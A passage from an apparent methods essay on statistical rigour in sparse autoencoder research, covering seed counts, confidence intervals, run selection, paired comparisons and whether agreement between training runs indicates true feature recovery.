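mean ± t · s/√n

where t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 4.30 for three runs and 2.09 for 20.

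Some claims concern an event, such as full recovery, instead of an average. If each run succeeds with probability p, all n runs fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with no successes:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs | 95% interval for the mean, in standard deviations | Upper bound after zero successes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ± 8.98 | 78% |
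| 3 | ± 2.48 | 63% |
| 5 | ± 1.24 | 45% |
| 10 | ± 0.72 | 26% |
| 20 | ± 0.47 | 14% |

Going from three runs to five halves the width of the confidence interval. An experimenter needs 59 runs without a success to show that the success rate is probably below 5%. Similarly, three successes in three runs show only that the success rate is probably above 37%.

Plascencia applies this bound to 200 runs, none of which achieved a full recovery. The 20 runs in one setting give an upper bound of 13.9% on the success rate. Pooling all 200 lowers the bound to 1.49%, but only for the average over the ten settings, so the rate in one setting could be higher. Both bounds apply only to new initial weights. For new draws of the feature directions, the sample size is one and the bound is 95%. Large random draws resemble each other, so the rate is probably much lower, but the runs don't test this.

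Rates between zero and one are also uncertain with 20 runs. In the setting with 512 latents, Plascencia found split features (features with at least two matching latents) in 5 of 20 runs. The 95% interval for that rate is 9% to 49%.

Three seeds give only a rough estimate of recovery in Bal's comparison of L1 and TopK SAEs. The best L1 setting recovered a share of 0.77 of the features, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Multiplying that standard deviation by 2.48 gives a margin of 0.27, so the interval runs from 0.50 to 1.04. The lower limit is only half of the features. The upper limit is impossible because a share can't exceed 1, which suggests that the normal approximation is poor here.

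The interval should probably be wider still. Each score is a number of features divided by 22, and only the counts 14, 17 and 20 fit the published mean and standard deviation, and only if the standard deviation was calculated by dividing by the number of runs. The interval formula requires dividing by one less than that, which raises the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.14 and gives an interval of 0.43 to 1.11. Many numerical libraries divide by the number of runs by default, so papers need to state which version they use. With three runs, the two versions differ by 22%.

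The TopK SAE with k = 4 recovered all 22 features in each of its three runs. The standard deviation across runs is therefore zero, so the formula would give an interval of zero width, which is absurd. The bound for three successes is more informative and implies that the rate of full recovery is probably above 37%.

All three TopK runs did better than all three L1 runs. But if the methods were equally good, one would still beat the other this completely about one time in ten, so a two-sided test based only on ranks can't reach the usual 5% level with three runs per method. With four runs each, the probability falls to about 3%, and with five each, to 0.8%. Bal's conclusion that TopK is better at this sparsity may well be right, but two more seeds per method would have made it much safer.

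Standard deviations can also hide occasional failures. If a method works in 85% of runs and fails badly in the rest, the chance of seeing no failures is 61% with three seeds and 4% with 20. This matters for SAEs because different training runs can reach quite different solutions.

### From 2 features to 18

The degraded SAE in Bal's study had k = 13. Across three seeds, it recovered a mean fraction of 0.11 of the 22 features, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The only per-seed feature counts that fit those figures are 1, 2 and 4. In the later rerun, which used one seed, an SAE with the same k recovered 18 features.

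Ordinary variation between seeds is unlikely to explain this. If scores are roughly normal, we can predict from these three counts, with about 97.5% confidence, that a fourth run will recover fewer than 10 features. Three runs are a weak basis for any prediction, but 18 is far above that limit.

Bal explains how the new pipeline could produce different weights. The original code ran on several processor threads, which can add decimals in a different order each time. This changes the last digit of the sum, and training can amplify that difference. The new pipeline uses one thread and a fixed order of operations.

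The difference between Linux and Windows has a similar cause. Compilers for the two systems produced different versions of the same software library, which changed the number of recovered features from 18 to 19. The good SAE's counts didn't change.

These explanations don't account for the jump from about 2 to 18. A change in rounding acts much like a new seed, so its effect should stay within the usual spread between seeds. Bal doesn't identify any other change. The rerun may have retrained the small network that supplies the true features, which would have changed those features, or the training code may have changed in some other way.

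Matched latents that never fire appeared again in the rerun, which Bal calls an accidental robustness check that the main finding passed. But the study had chosen the k = 13 SAE as its example of poor recovery, and in the rerun that SAE recovered 18 of 22 features, too many for it to serve as that example. The rerun therefore can't confirm what the original comparison showed about badly degraded SAEs.

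The rerun reproduced the result but did not replicate it. Getting identical output from identical code rules out some mistakes, but it doesn't add a second independent run. The whole pipeline takes about three minutes on an ordinary processor, so running 20 seeds would take an hour and would show whether 18 is typical of the new setup.

### Which run to show

A heatmap can show only one run, which the experimenter has to choose. Picking the best run inflates the result, and the inflation grows with the number of runs. If scores are normally distributed, the best run is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean with three runs, 1.16 with five and 1.87 with 20. Comparing the best of 20 runs of a new method with the best of three runs of an old one therefore gives the new method an advantage of about one standard deviation, even if the two are equally good.

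The effect is larger for a claim that a method *can* recover the features. If the method succeeds in one run out of ten, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 runs produces a clean heatmap. It is fine to show that heatmap as proof that training can reach the solution, as long as the caption gives the number of failed runs.

To show a typical run, the experimenter can rank the runs by recovery score and plot the heatmap of the median run. Setting this rule before looking at the heatmaps prevents the experimenter from favouring the cleanest one. A row of dots beside the heatmap can show the score of every run. With five or ten small models, there is usually room to include every heatmap.

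Pooling the features from all runs into one histogram avoids choosing a run but hides how the runs differ. Plascencia plots the best cosines from 20 runs this way. If such a histogram showed half of the features with cosines near 1, every run might have recovered half of them, or half of the runs might have recovered all of them. Training several SAEs and looking for a way to identify the good ones could help in the second case but not in the first.

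Choosing the run with the lowest training loss is legitimate if the experimenter does so for every method and treats the selection as part of the method. This can also be done on language models, where the true features are unknown and nobody can select by cosine with them. Each repetition then includes the whole procedure, so 20 repetitions of training five SAEs and keeping the one with the lowest loss require 100 training runs. Selecting by loss may not help much, because false dictionaries can have a lower loss than the true one. In Plascencia's runs, it could hardly have separated the SAEs, since their final losses agreed to three decimal places.

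### Pairing seeds to compare methods

Some datasets are harder than others, and this variation can hide a difference between two methods. Giving both methods the same datasets removes much of it. In this invented example, each seed fixes the features, the correlations and the training samples:

| Seed | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
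| 3 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

Ignoring the pairing gives a 95% interval of −0.08 to 0.16 for the mean difference, so either method could be better. The five paired differences have a standard deviation of only 0.01, which gives a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.05.

Two methods run with the same seed number can still get different data, which breaks the pairing. This happens if one method draws more random numbers when it sets up its weights, because every later draw will then differ. Separate random streams for the features, the samples and the weights prevent this. Plascencia derives such streams from a single published master seed.

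Pairing helps only if the analysis uses it. In their language-model experiments, Korznikov and colleagues gave the models they compared the same initial weights and data order, but tested the differences with Welch's t-test, which treats the two groups as unrelated. On finding concepts with a single latent, fully trained JumpReLU SAEs scored 0.704 and SAEs with a frozen random decoder scored 0.702, over three seeds each. Without the pairing, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±0.07, so either kind of SAE could plausibly be better by several hundredths. A paired analysis of the same runs might narrow that interval.

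### When a few seeds are enough

One could reasonably object that three or five seeds are plenty, because averages over thousands of latents hardly vary between runs. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results, the standard deviations of MCC, F1 and variance explained over five seeds were too small to see in the plots for most architectures. If the standard deviation is 0.005, five seeds determine the mean to within about 0.006, which is ample for ranking architectures whose scores differ by several hundredths.

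The objection holds because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the spread. The size of the SAEs wouldn't be enough, since the formula for correlated results shows that even with many latents the spread can be large if something affects all of them at once. A few pilot runs show whether it is. The small spread also applies only to new training runs on the same benchmark. But they found the same broad pattern when they changed the correlations, frequencies and hierarchy, which is better evidence that the ranking holds elsewhere than more seeds on the original data would have been.

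Average recovery can also be stable across runs when the SAEs find different features. If each run recovers a different random half of the features, the average never changes, but any particular feature has only a 50% chance of being recovered. Claims about individual features, or about a small group such as the rarest ones, need a separate count of how often those features are recovered across runs.

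Korznikov and colleagues report no seed count or error bars for their synthetic experiment, in which TopK recovered 99.9% of equally frequent features and BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200. Their main sweeps on language models used one seed per setting, except for three seeds at one value of L0, so the synthetic results may also come from single runs. Sampling error over 3,200 features is tiny, but results could still differ greatly between seeds if training sometimes finds the true dictionary and sometimes misses it. One successful run is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%, and one failed run with a rate as high as 95%.

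The ranking is better supported than the individual percentages. TopK came first among the four architectures in both synthetic regimes and at both values of k on the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. If the order were random each time, TopK would come first all four times with probability 1/256.

Running more seeds would take little compute in tests of this kind. An SAE on the benchmark takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on one high-end GPU, so 20 seeds take five to seven hours per setting. The language-model SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours each, so 20 seeds of one setting would take ten days on the same hardware. Using few seeds is therefore easier to excuse on language models than on synthetic data.

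### Agreement between runs as a substitute for known features

A language model has no known features to match against, but an experimenter can still match the latents of one SAE run to those of another. If SAEs find the features the model uses, different runs should find the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different random seeds often learn different latents. Their two Pythia SAEs shared only 42% of their latents, and SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. After they trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

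This last figure shows that latents differ greatly in how reproducible they are. If each latent had an independent 42% chance of appearing in any other run, about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight others. The actual share was 35%, so some latents must appear in nearly every run and others almost never. Paulo and Belrose fitted a curve to the decline and found that it levels off above zero, so training more SAEs may never produce a complete list.

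The latents that fired most often tended to appear in every run, while the rarest tended to appear in only one. Agreement between runs fell when the SAEs had more latents or could use more of them at once, and it rose with longer training. Agreement was higher for L1 SAEs than for TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents were shared, but those studies used smaller SAEs with L1 penalties.

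SAEs can also agree because they started from the same random seed. Researchers at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that this was true of every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection. Another group had matched latents between SAEs from neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that the good matches depended on the shared seed. A test of agreement therefore needs SAEs with independent initial weights, although a paired comparison of methods might use the same initial weights for each method.

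Song and colleagues argue that the field should prioritize this kind of consistency and measure it routinely. A team can't check or build on a finding about a latent if its own SAE has no counterpart to that latent. Their measure, the pairwise dictionary MCC, is the MCC between the dictionaries of two runs, so it can be computed without knowing the true features. They report 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations and conclude that a suitable architecture can make SAEs consistent. They also found that consistent latents tended to have similar explanations in different runs, and that on synthetic data the measure reliably tracked recovery of the true features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) further studies which features are stable.

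The 0.80 is an average cosine, while the 42% is the share of latents that meet a threshold in both the encoder and the decoder, so the two figures don't contradict each other. The SAEs also differed in size and training.

### Reproducible mistakes

Whether agreement indicates recovery depends on whether the errors differ between runs. Suppose the latents for feature f in two runs each have a cosine of c with it, and write each latent as the part along f plus an error, where e and e′ are the directions of the two errors, with length 1:

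d = c·f + √(1 − c²)·e

d′ = c·f + √(1 − c²)·e′

d · d′ = c² + (1 − c²)(e · e′)

If the errors are unrelated, e · e′ is close to zero in a high-dimensional space and the agreement is about c². An agreement of 0.80 would then mean a cosine of about 0.89 with the true feature, so agreement would understate recovery. If both runs make the same error, e · e′ is 1 and the agreement is 1 for any c. The proxy proposed by Song and colleagues should therefore work well when the errors come from random variation in training, and fail when a wrong solution has a lower loss than the correct one.

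In the earlier two-feature example, where a false dictionary has no error, all runs that learn that dictionary agree perfectly, although their MCC with the true features is only 0.85. Hedging and absorption can be just as consistent across runs, because they result from correlations and hierarchy in the data, which stay the same. A better optimiser could even increase agreement while reducing recovery, because it would reach the false solution more reliably.

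Insufficient training can also produce the same wrong answer with every seed. Bal trained small networks with as many dimensions as features, using three seeds per setting. Each feature should have had its own dimension, but in the sparsest setting about 82% of features appeared to share dimensions because rare features had received too few updates. Increasing training from 1,500 to 8,000 steps removed the effect completely. More seeds at 1,500 steps would only have made the wrong result look more certain. Bal noticed the error because the correct answer was known in advance.

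Plascencia's SAEs may be a larger-scale example. In every setting, all 20 runs reached the same kind of poor solution, with nearly equal losses and similar recovery scores. The study doesn't report whether the runs learned the same latents. If they did, an experimenter without the true features would have seen consistent SAEs with excellent reconstruction and might have concluded that the SAEs had recovered the features. If each run learned different latents, low agreement between runs would have exposed the problem. The repository includes final weights for at least some settings, so anyone could check those by matching the runs to one another.

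Low agreement means that at least one dictionary is incomplete or inaccurate, because two complete and accurate dictionaries have to match. If two latents each have a cosine of at least 0.95 with the same feature, their cosine with each other is at least 2 × 0.95² − 1, or 0.805. If a matched pair has a lower cosine than that, the two latents can't both have recovered the same feature at the 0.95 threshold.

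But low agreement between seeds doesn't show that the individual latents are wrong. Suppose one run's 4,096 latents perfectly match a random quarter of the 16,384 features, and a second run's latents match another random quarter. The two SAEs share only about 25% of their latents, although every latent in both is correct. The same may be true of language-model SAEs, because nobody knows how many features there are. Paulo and Belrose found that many unshared latents had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, although its cosine similarity with its matched latent in the other SAE was only 0.10. This is weak evidence that each run finds a different subset of the features, because SAEs with nearly random directions also score well on interpretability.

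Synthetic data can separate these possibilities. After training several SAEs on the same features, an experimenter can measure each latent's cosine with the nearest true feature and its agreement across runs, meaning its average cosine with the matched latents in the other runs. Latents that score high on both are reproducible recoveries. A latent that is close to a true feature but has low agreement suggests a real feature that only some runs find. High agreement without a close true feature suggests a systematic error. If such errors are common on synthetic data with realistic correlations and hierarchy, agreement between SAEs trained on a language model is poor evidence of recovery.
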